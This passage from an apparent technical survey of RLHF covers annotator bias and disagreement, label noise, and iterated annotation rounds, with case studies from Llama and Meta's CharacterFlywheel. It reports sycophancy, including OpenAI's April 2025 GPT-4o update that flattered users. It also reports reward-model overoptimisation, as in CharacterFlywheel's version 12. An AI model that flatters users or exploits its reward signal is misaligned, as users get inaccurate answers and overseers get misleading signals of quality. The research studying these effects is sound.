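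A checkpoint with a low supervised score can therefore also end up with a better result after training on preference data. But GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, and another AI judge scored the responses, so the experiment does not show what people would prefer. The sampling limit cannot explain the result, because DPO trained on a fixed set of responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that standard fine-tuning had already made the preferred responses so likely, and the rejected ones so unlikely, that the model learned less from comparing them during DPO.

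### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes existing responses more likely, the checkpoint firmly limits what the final policy can do. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Much of the evidence comes from comparing pass@k before and after training, as Yue and colleagues did in a 2025 study that Qu summarises. Their trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the original models often caught up when allowed many attempts.

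We would expect this pattern if training only changes the probabilities of existing solutions. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 5% to 90%. Its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises only from 96% to nearly 100%. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues further supported this view with experiments that controlled the models' pretraining data. They found that reinforcement learning mostly concentrated the models' responses on patterns they had already learned.

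In other studies, models trained with reinforcement learning showed abilities that the starting model did not seem to have. Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to apply one to the result of the other, a skill the models could use in new settings. Bansal and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended to narrow the range of responses, while reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints could improve results whether the model had one attempt or many.

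Qu argues that both sides can be right because the answer depends on the starting model. The experiment with digit strings produced both patterns. After 300 combined examples, Qwen3-1.7B could already solve 89% of problems at least once in 64 attempts (its pass@64), and reinforcement learning mainly made its successes more consistent. After only 100 examples, its pass@64 was 18%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 48%.

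Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, so in a strict sense reinforcement learning can only make responses the model could already produce more likely. But Gemma went from no successes in 9,600 attempts on new problems to solving them almost half the time, which for any practical purpose is a new ability. Pass@k alone cannot settle the question, because failure in 64 attempts does not prove that a model would fail in 10,000. With enough attempts, a model may also guess a short answer without being able to work it out.

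Ordinary RLHF probably changes how often a model uses its existing abilities more than it adds new ones. It uses few responses per prompt, the KL penalty discourages large changes, and in Shen and colleagues' experiments it only matched best-of-five selection. If a checkpoint almost never produces the responses a team wants, adding examples of them to the supervised data may therefore work better than training longer against the reward model.

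## What annotators put into the labels

A reward model learns to predict annotators' choices, whatever the reasons behind them. Some choices reflect the quality of the responses. Others come from carelessness, from habits that most annotators share, or from values on which people differ. These problems can look alike in a dataset, but they need different remedies:

| Problem | Example | Effect of adding annotators | Possible remedy |
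|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | An annotator skims two long answers and guesses | Mistakes tend to cancel out | Check questions, a clearer screen, more votes |
| Shared bias | Most annotators favour long, confident or flattering answers | The bias remains | Correct the reward, or test the policy for the bias |
| Difference of values | People disagree about whether a joke is offensive | The split becomes clearer | Decide whose judgement should count |

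### Hiring, instructions and the screen

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators partly for their agreement with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%, according to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). In 2022, Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Screening for agreement gives more consistent labels, but partly by removing people who see the task differently.

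For a smaller project, *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 34 crowd workers on 25 pairs of responses and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. With only 25 pairs, someone who would agree on 60% of pairs in the long run has about a 15% chance of passing, and someone who would agree on 80% has an 11% chance of failing.

Workers were instructed to consider whether a response was helpful, natural and accurate, but also to use their own aesthetic preferences. Two careful people could follow these instructions and disagree, with one choosing the more accurate answer and the other the better written one. Workers could mark a response as "better" or only "slightly better", and they chose "slightly better" for about 18% of pairs. The researchers then merged the two options for training, so the reward model received the same label for a marginal difference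 as for a clear one.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The last column below shows the results of applying this formula to published agreement rates, with adjustments for choices among four texts and for comparison with a majority vote.

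| Judges | Task | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2019 | Best of four texts | about 60% | 76% |
| Researchers, 2020 | Better of two summaries | 73% | 84% |
| InstructGPT annotators, 2022 | Better of two responses | 72.6% | 84% |
| AlpacaFarm crowd workers, 2023 | Better of two responses, against the majority of three others | 66% | 74% |

The implied accuracy is correct only if the assumptions hold. If the longer response is worse in 30% of pairs and two annotators always choose the longer one, they agree every time but are right only 70% of the time. If two annotators make no mistakes in reporting their own tastes, but their tastes differ on 30% of pairs, the formula gives each an accuracy of 82%.

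Annotators do share some habits. The AlpacaFarm workers preferred the longer response 62% of the time and responses with lists 69% of the time. Some of this may reflect real quality, but agreement rates don't measure how much. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that annotators who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, and agreement checks would then miss it.

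Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets were also systematically biased. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These figures do not measure how much removing those annotators would change a model trained on the labels.

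### Three psychiatrists, one rubric

Annotators with professional training can still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes with a shared rubric, each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

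The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. Values below 0.40 count as poor. The table also gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for agreement worse than chance.

| Factor | Correlation, one rater | Correlation, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
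| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All eight factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Annotators disagreed most where mistakes could be most dangerous. Their scores differed from the average by about 0.60 points on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

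In interviews, the psychiatrists described different standards for boundaries, which explains the lowest figure. One gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that the second gave a 4.

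Averaging the ratings of about nine such psychiatrists would raise the pooled reliability to 0.75, by the standard formula. But averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard. A more detailed rubric could make the scores agree by requiring the reminder, but someone would first have to decide that the stricter psychiatrist was right.

The result may overstate how much raters would disagree when comparing two responses. This type of correlation counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same response. Jafari and colleagues also had only three raters and did not train a model on their scores.

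### Flipping labels at random

Dubois and colleagues tested how label errors affect training. They replaced human annotators with 13 simulated ones, built from OpenAI models with different prompts, and flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels at random. They trained a reward model on each set and used it for best-of-n selection. The smallest share of flipped labels that caused overoptimisation as n grew was 25%, and the effect generally became stronger with more flips.

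Randomly flipping labels weakens a preference without reversing it. If 88% of careful annotators would prefer response A, flipping a quarter of the labels reduces this to 69%, and the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 2 to 0.8. The reward model would still rank A higher given unlimited data, but with the 10,000 pairs in this project, the noise leaves larger errors in the scores, which selection then amplifies.

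The 25% threshold comes from one dataset, one selection method and simulated judges. Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation even with a perfectly consistent simulated annotator, so noise is not necessary for it.

Dubois and colleagues also trained policies with PPO on different labels and asked people to compare the results with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Labels used for PPO | Human win rate |
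|---|---|
| None (supervised checkpoint) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt, no flips | 50% |
| Human crowd workers | 55% |

The noisy simulated labels brought no improvement, but noise cannot explain all the results in the table. The human labels gave the best policy even though they were much less consistent than GPT-4's. A single human choice differed from the majority about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. The human labels probably did better because they reflected the tastes of people like those who judged the final responses.

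### Ratings from different groups

Changing who rates the responses can also change the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Everyone rated responses from the same pool of 1,761 on gender-related topics. The researchers used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

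| Groups compared | Quality measured | Difference in score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

These differences are 3 to 5 percentage points. In each case, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women rated the responses as more toxic than men did, and liberal and White raters saw less emotional awareness in them than conservative and Black raters did. Strict ratings may simply push a model further from its starting behaviour. The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard, which may be closer to one group's than another's. Ali and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but this does not rule out such a bias.

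People within each group also disagreed widely. Alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, so a person's group predicts their individual judgement poorly.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a representative panel gives a better model than a larger, unbalanced pool. They used PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from people around the world that includes details of each rater's background. A lottery like those used for citizens' assemblies picked 145 of the 1,394 available raters to match the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO separately on the panel's choices, on the full pool's choices, and on the full pool's choices with more weight given to people the lottery was likely to pick.

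An AI judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models' answers against 75 principles from a broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults. The panel's model won 61.8% of comparisons with the full pool's model, and the weighted model won 52.0%.

Representation alone can't easily explain the gap between these two results. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting the pool gives the same training objective as the panel does on average, across all the panels the lottery could draw. If representation caused most of the improvement, the weighted model should have done nearly as well. The panel supplied only a tenth as many comparisons, so training repeated each one about 20 times instead of twice, although the ranking held when the researchers shortened training. They also drew only one panel. A model trained on 145 people chosen at random would be a better test, but the five models they compared did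 not include one.

### Rating scales and majority votes

How researchers process the ratings can matter more than who gave them. Ali and colleagues trained models on several versions of the same toxicity ratings and measured the change from the untuned models.

| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
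| All ratings, reduced to two points without neutral ones | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of that advantage may come from having more data. The responses had about three ratings each, and raters agreed completely on only about 15% of them, so keeping only the unanimous ones probably left a few hundred examples. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one score per response, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that the strength of people's opinions is useful to the model and that majority voting discards it.

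The comparison of scales is indirect because all the annotators used a five-point scale and the researchers merged the points afterwards. People who see only two options might choose differently. None of these experiments changed only the written instructions, so they don't show how much a better explanation of the task would improve the trained model.

### Agreement with the user

Annotators can unintentionally teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

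*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how such a bias passes from the comparisons to the reward model and then to the policy. Training makes agreement more common if, among the starting policy's responses, those that agree with the user receive higher rewards on average. The KL-penalised objective can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. If a share p of annotators prefers one kind of response to another and the reward model learns this exactly, the best policy multiplies the odds of the preferred kind by

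(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose that a policy initially agrees with mistaken users half the time, and annotators prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time. If β is 0.1, the best policy agrees 88% of the time.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the pooled PRISM ratings, then invited 530 of the original raters back two years later to talk to several models without knowing which was which. The raters preferred the trained model to the original, although the trained model was more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The raters whose feedback had trained these traits into the model still rewarded them in short conversations, so asking them to evaluate the model would not expose the problem. The study did not measure whether they would still like the model after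 months of use.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model. The new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Standard evaluations and trials with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

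Unlike hired annotators, these raters had no instructions, chose when to click, and often judged responses to their own ideas and plans. The update also combined several changes, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes the evidence in this area as mostly observational for the same reason.

If a team can identify sycophantic responses, it can correct for the bias during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the policy that stays closest to the ordinary RLHF result without agreeing with users more than the starting model did. This correction would not remove sycophancy the starting model already had.

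### Three roles for annotators

Whether a disagreement counts as an error depends on why a company uses annotators. Coyne, a philosopher, distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their decision counts because they represent the public, even if the designers disagree.

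| Role | Whom to choose | Check agreement? | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Yes, with the designers and one another | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes, with one another | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | No | Keep the share of votes on each side |
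| Authority | A random, representative group | No | Choose a fair rule; majority vote is the usual starting point |

How a company should handle the psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries depends on what it wants from annotators. If it wants them to extend its own policy, it could state the policy and treat departures from it as mistakes. To learn what psychiatrists think, it would need a much larger group and should record the disagreement.

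Coyne argues that some annotator roles conflict when combined. A company cannot claim that annotators represent the public if it removes those who disagree with its researchers. Such a claim could also make the company seem less responsible for the model's behaviour than it is. Vague instructions create a similar conflict, because some annotators may guess what the company wants while others report their own views. Coyne therefore recommends separating the questions and choosing a role for annotators in each. For example, a team could ask experts whether a medical claim is true and a representative group whether the wording is offensive.

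### Check questions and clearer screens

Many teams mix questions with known answers into the labeling work to catch careless annotators. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. They took as candidates the pairs on which a reward model was most certain. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain.

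In a test with 90 annotators, realistic check questions separated good work from bad better than obvious ones such as "Please select the first option". With the realistic questions, accuracy on the remaining pairs differed more between annotators who passed every check and those who failed at least one.

Paid annotators can respond to check questions by working just hard enough to pass. Under Liu and colleagues' theoretical model, the uncertainty about who passes therefore shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of only about 2.4. Check questions also do little about shared bias. If the reward model used to select them gives higher scores to long answers, the test may reward annotators who also prefer long answers.

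A better annotation interface can reduce honest mistakes. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) splits each response into separate claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two responses. In a study with 160 people, this raised accuracy by 4.7% on average and by 6.4% when people were unsure, but each comparison took 18 seconds longer. That could be a substantial increase, since *AlpacaFarm* expected a comparison to take up to about a minute.

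"Accuracy" here means matching the labels in an existing dataset of human preferences, which may contain the same shared biases. Shi and colleagues caution that their screen is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues trained a policy on the improved labels, so the benefit to a finished model is unknown.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Where people's values differ, a team can keep every vote instead of recording only the majority's choice. If three of five annotators prefer response A, a reward model trained on all five votes learns a 60% preference, which is a score gap of about 0.4. Training only on the majority's choice doesn't limit the preference to 60%, so the model may learn a much larger gap.

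Keeping the votes does not make the policy reflect the split. By the formula above, a 60% preference with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of A by about 58. A policy that started at even odds would then choose A 98% of the time. Recording disagreement therefore helps most if the team also uses it in training or deployment, for example by weakening the reward for disputed cases or offering different users different responses.

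So far, the evidence that separate models for each user would help is modest. Kirk and colleagues trained one version of their model to adapt to each rater's earlier choices. The raters liked it only slightly more than the version trained on everyone's ratings together.

Annotators could also explain their choices. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts and describe how their background had influenced them. The explanations showed that different parts of a person's identity mattered for different texts, which a fixed list of demographic details would miss. Some workers also reconsidered their views. But two rounds of judgements took 32 minutes on average, and the task could be emotionally demanding. At that pace, collecting explanations is practical for a small set of disputed cases but not for tens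 of thousands of comparisons.

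## What repeated rounds of annotation do to the final model

When RLHF runs in rounds, annotators compare the latest policy's responses, their choices train the next reward model, and that reward model trains the next policy. Each round corrects the reward model on the kinds of response the policy now produces. But comparisons become harder and less informative as the responses grow more alike, and a policy damaged in one round may not recover in the next. In a controlled experiment with small models and a simulated annotator, the best schedule pooled all the comparisons and restarted the policy from the supervised checkpoint every round.

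### How new comparisons correct the reward model

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the simplest form of the loop. Each round adds one new comparison to the earlier ones, trains the reward model on all of them, and then trains the policy again. In practice, a round usually contains thousands of comparisons, because people take time to label them and each retraining takes computing power.

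New comparisons help because training makes the reward model's errors easier to find. Suppose the supervised checkpoint puts an invented quotation in 2% of its responses, and the reward model mistakenly rewards this. Annotators can correct the error only by comparing a response that has an invented quotation with one that doesn't. If a fraction q of responses have invented quotations, a random pair contains one of each kind with probability 2q(1 − q).

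| Share of responses with the flaw | Useful pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 39 |
| 23% | 354 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 86% | 241 |
| 99% | 20 |

The first round would contain only about 39 useful pairs per 1,000, meaning pairs in which exactly one response invents a quotation. If the policy then learned to invent quotations in 86% of its responses, the next round would contain about 241. But if the flaw spread to 99% of responses, both responses in almost every pair would contain invented quotations, and annotators could rarely choose one without them. Pairing the policy's responses with those of an older or different model would then be more useful.

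Annotators also have to recognise the flaw, so new rounds cannot correct a bias that they share.

### Why comparisons get harder

The same arithmetic applies to quality in general. If a policy answers a prompt well half the time, a random pair of its responses contains one good and one poor answer 50% of the time. Once it answers well 90% of the time, this falls to 18%. Annotators then mostly choose between two good answers, where the differences are finer. Each of these votes carries little information, so the same annotation budget yields less in later rounds.

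A team can widen the gap by giving the policy harder prompts, pairing responses from two different models, or raising the temperature so that the model chooses each token more randomly. All three change what the annotators see, which makes rounds harder to compare.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta documented this process in unusual detail for Llama 2, released in 2023. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and rated the difference on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure.

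Over the 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better" or unsure votes rose sharply, and the share of "significantly better" votes fell. Meta attributed this to the improved models often giving annotators two equally good responses. However, Meta also brought in more annotators and asked for more complex prompts over time, so the votes reflect more than the models' improvement.

Close pairs were also hard for the helpfulness reward model, which agreed with 80.7% of the "significantly better" votes, 67.5% of the "better" ones, 60.9% of the "slightly better" ones and 54.7% of the closest. If votes were spread evenly over the four ratings, its average accuracy would be 66%. If the shares were instead 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the same model would average 62%. A team that tracks only average accuracy could therefore mistake harder comparisons for a worse reward model.

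Llama 2 also showed a risk of training only on responses from the latest round. Meta trained the early versions with rejection sampling, which generates several responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring one. The third version trained only on responses from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures.

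In Meta's tests, the best temperature for finding high-scoring responses rose to between 1.2 and 1.3 after RLHF, which suggests that the policy's responses had become less varied. In the next round, Meta had annotators compare the new model's responses with the previous model's, so the same votes could train the reward model and show whether the policy had improved.

For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta ran six rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. It used different data for the two kinds of preference training:

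- The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.
- DPO trained mainly on the latest batches, which contained responses from the best models of earlier rounds.

This difference makes sense because of what each method learns. A reward model has to rank many kinds of response, so an old comparison is still useful if people would make the same choice today. With DPO, old responses may only teach the policy to avoid mistakes it no longer makes.

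Meta discarded close pairs for both purposes, keeping only those in which the annotator had rated one response "better" or "significantly better". As close pairs become more common, this rule discards more of the annotations the team has paid for. Annotators could also edit the response they preferred, producing a third response that ranked above the other two. Editing can therefore supply an example of better behaviour even when the model's own responses are nearly equal.

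These histories show how a large company organised its rounds, but not how much the rounds themselves contributed to the final model, because the amount of data, the prompts and the training methods also changed from round to round.

### Fifteen versions of a social chat model

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a longer series at Meta. They trained a model to play the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, they made 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven of them before the public launch.

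Each version after the launch went through roughly the same cycle:

1. Staff, contractors and the public talked to the latest model.
2. Annotators compared alternative responses, either in stored conversations (static data) or while chatting with the model themselves (interactive data).
3. The reward models trained on all the comparisons so far.
4. The next model went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.
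5. In a seven-day A/B test, randomly chosen users received the new model and others kept the old one.

The target was engagement, measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engaged with the characters at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight models deployed after the launch improved both measures, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

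More engagement doesn't necessarily mean better responses, since a flattering or habit-forming model could also keep people talking. Changes other than the rounds of annotation also contributed to the gains. Adding image generation to version 9 raised breadth by 1.7%, and in a separate test, switching from online DPO to GRPO raised it by 1.52%. The focus on engagement may also have harmed other abilities. By version 7, the model scored 50.5% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama 3 model of the same size.

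Each round improved the model only slightly. Before the launch, human evaluators preferred each new version to the previous one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward models predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. Small gains can still add up. The win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. If that rise were split evenly over the four updates, the Bradley-Terry formula would give each version a win rate of about 52.3% over the previous one, which is consistent with the direct comparisons.

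### How quickly the reward models went out of date

Nie and colleagues also tested how well each reward model predicted the next batch of comparisons. The table shows each model's accuracy on the new batch, followed by the accuracy of the next reward model, whose training data included that batch. Random guessing would give 50%.

| New batch | Static data | Interactive data |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% → 72.1% | 50.3% → 64.4% |
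| November 2024 | 55.7% → 72.5% | 51.0% → 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% → 74.2% | 54.6% → 66.9% |

On interactive data, the reward models' accuracy was close to chance on batches collected only about four to six weeks after the latest data they were trained on. Inconsistent labels cannot fully explain this, because they would limit old and new reward models alike. The new batches must have contained patterns that the older models had not learned, which could have come from new kinds of response or conversation, or from changes in how annotators judged them.

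Adding new batches didn't make the reward models perform worse on old ones. The December model scored 74.2% on the static data from September, slightly above the 72.5% of the model trained in September. Nie and colleagues credit their nearly constant annotation guidelines, which kept old and new labels compatible. Pooling old and new labels could work less well after a major change in the guidelines, because the same pair might then have a different correct answer.

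Reward models this weak could still improve the next policy. The annotators' pairs exclude many easy cases, since the researchers removed pairs with large differences in features such as length and emoji count. A reward model may fail on the remaining pairs and still separate very poor responses from good ones during training.

The researchers also ran an A/B test of two models trained from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is good evidence from real users that old data can limit a policy's performance, but the experiment varied the age of the prompts, not the age of the preference labels.

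### The failure of version 12

Version 12 was the exception among the deployed models, leaving breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reducing depth by 2.9%. According to the reward model for user traffic, it won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor, whereas earlier successful versions had typically won 50% to 65%. On internal traffic, from conversations with staff and contractors, its win rate according to the reward model for that traffic fell to 43.7%.

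Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had overoptimised the reward model for user traffic. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, treat anything above 65% as a warning, and check whether the two reward models disagree. Versions 13 to 15, developed under these rules, again had positive engagement results.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from a single failure. They did not report retraining version 12 with only the amount of optimisation reduced. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the researchers responded by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data. Either change could have contributed to the recovery. Emojis alone probably did not cause the failure, because version 11 had raised depth by 18.2% even though its emoji use had also jumped.

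The 65% limit may not suit other teams, since a win rate depends on the reward model and on how often a team releases a new version. Disagreement between the two reward models is probably a more general warning sign. Comparing the two resembles a check with a held-out judge, and a team can do it before any users see the new model.

### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

The training histories of production models can't show which schedule is best, because developers change too many things at once. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) varied the training choices separately. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the annotator, labelling responses to 1,000 prompts per round. They ran four rounds, each with 6,000 steps of PPO,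 and repeated most conditions eight times.

| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Latest round; a sample from all rounds; everything pooled | Pooling did best |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model; average or lowest score of all; average of their parameters | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Start of the policy | Supervised checkpoint; previous policy; a mixture | The supervised checkpoint was safest |

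In the first round, the true reward collapsed below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the checkpoint. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance under all three rules for choosing which rounds' comparisons to train the reward model on. One rule used only the latest round, which gave the reward model no more comparisons than it had in the first, so the improvement must have come largely from labelling more relevant responses.

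Pooling gave the highest true reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round it gave the reward model four times as many comparisons as the other rules did. An equal-sized sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of pooling's advantage probably came from the amount of data rather than its variety. Each round added only 1,000 comparisons, which is very few for training a reward model, so the advantage may be smaller for a team that collects 100,000 per round.

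A team could keep its old reward models and average their scores instead of retraining one model on the pooled data from every round. With 70-million-parameter reward models, this did not clearly beat using only the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest improved results substantially, and by the fourth round came close to pooling the data. Both methods require running every old reward model during training. Averaging the models' parameters into a single model avoids this, but brought no significant overall gain.

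When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A policy that combined comparisons by the same rule but restarted from the supervised checkpoint improved every round. Long training had lowered the first policy's entropy, so it produced few alternatives for a better reward model to reinforce.

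A compromise is to move the starting point only part of the way towards the previous policy:

new start = (1 − η) × old start + η × trained policy

The formula averages the models' parameters, and η sets how far the starting point moves. If η is 0, the starting point never changes, and if it is 1, training continues from the previous policy. Results improved steadily with this method, particularly with the larger reward model, but it also could not fix the worst overoptimised runs.

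When training restarts each round, the policy has to relearn everything from a checkpoint that may rarely generate the best responses. Meta's rejection sampling partly avoids this because the next supervised stage can train on the best responses from earlier rounds.

### Why the gains level off

For most methods in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gains became small after three rounds. The reward model had become more accurate, so there was less to correct. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round whichever options they chose.

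More rounds of annotation would not necessarily remove the reward model's flaws. A reward model is stable if a team can train a policy against it, collect comparisons of that policy's responses, retrain, and get the same reward model. Earlier research on models that change their own data proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. PPO can violate this condition because a slight change in scores can make a rare response common. The policy may then develop a new flaw each time a round of annotation corrects the previous one.

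This result does not establish three rounds as a general limit. The policy was tiny, and a very weak KL penalty let it move hundreds of nats from the checkpoint. The simulated annotator also judged by the same standard throughout. Meta's engagement results kept improving for far longer, although its team continued to add features and new kinds of data.

### Collecting labels in batches

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a different benefit of rounds, which is that early labels can show where later ones are needed. Their method combines AI and human labels:

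1. A language model labels every pair in a fixed dataset.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and scores both responses in each pair.
3. If it strongly agrees with a label, the label stays. If it strongly disagrees, the method reverses the label.
4. People label some of the pairs in which the disagreement is weaker.
5. The next reward model trains on a cleaner set, in which each human label appears several times, and the process repeats.

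On a dataset of conversations, this raised accuracy from 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% for the reward model, with human labels for only 6% of the data. In comparisons judged by an AI model, DPO policies trained on the resulting labels beat the supervised checkpoint 58.1% of the time, while policies trained on a full set of human labels beat it 55.7% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage to removing noisy pairs.

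The reward model was up to 4.2% more accurate by the fourth round when people labelled the pairs in batches instead of all at once. Smaller batches had no clear further benefit, so the researchers recommend splitting the labelling budget into about two batches. The responses stayed the same in every round, so the experiment measured only the benefit of choosing pairs better. A team that also generates new responses with each policy has another reason to use more rounds.

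Zhao and Jun found a related pattern when they trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data in batches of 50 labels. A method that chose pairs in advance, without using any labels, did well at first but then stopped improving. Choosing the pairs for which the current model's predictions were most uncertain gave slow progress at first but caught up later. This suggests starting with a broad batch and choosing later ones more selectively, although they measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy.

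### The price of more frequent rounds

With a simulated annotator, Asghari and colleagues saw a larger benefit from periodic RLHF when they updated the policy more often. But their periodic method retrained both models from the start on all the data so far. If a team divides its comparisons into R equal rounds and does this every time, total training grows by a factor of

(R + 1)/2

When training restarts each round, two rounds take 1.5 times as much training as one, and eight take 4.5 times as much. Updating after every 64 of 200,000 comparisons would mean 3,125 rounds and about 1,560 times as much training. The online method avoids this extra training by never restarting, so it lacks the protection that restarting provides.

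Human annotators add delays that simulated ones do not, because in each round a team must deploy a model, brief the annotators, wait for their labels and check the results. No study cited here compares different numbers of rounds using the same human annotators, the same total number of labels and newly generated responses in each round, so the best schedule for a full RLHF project remains uncertain.

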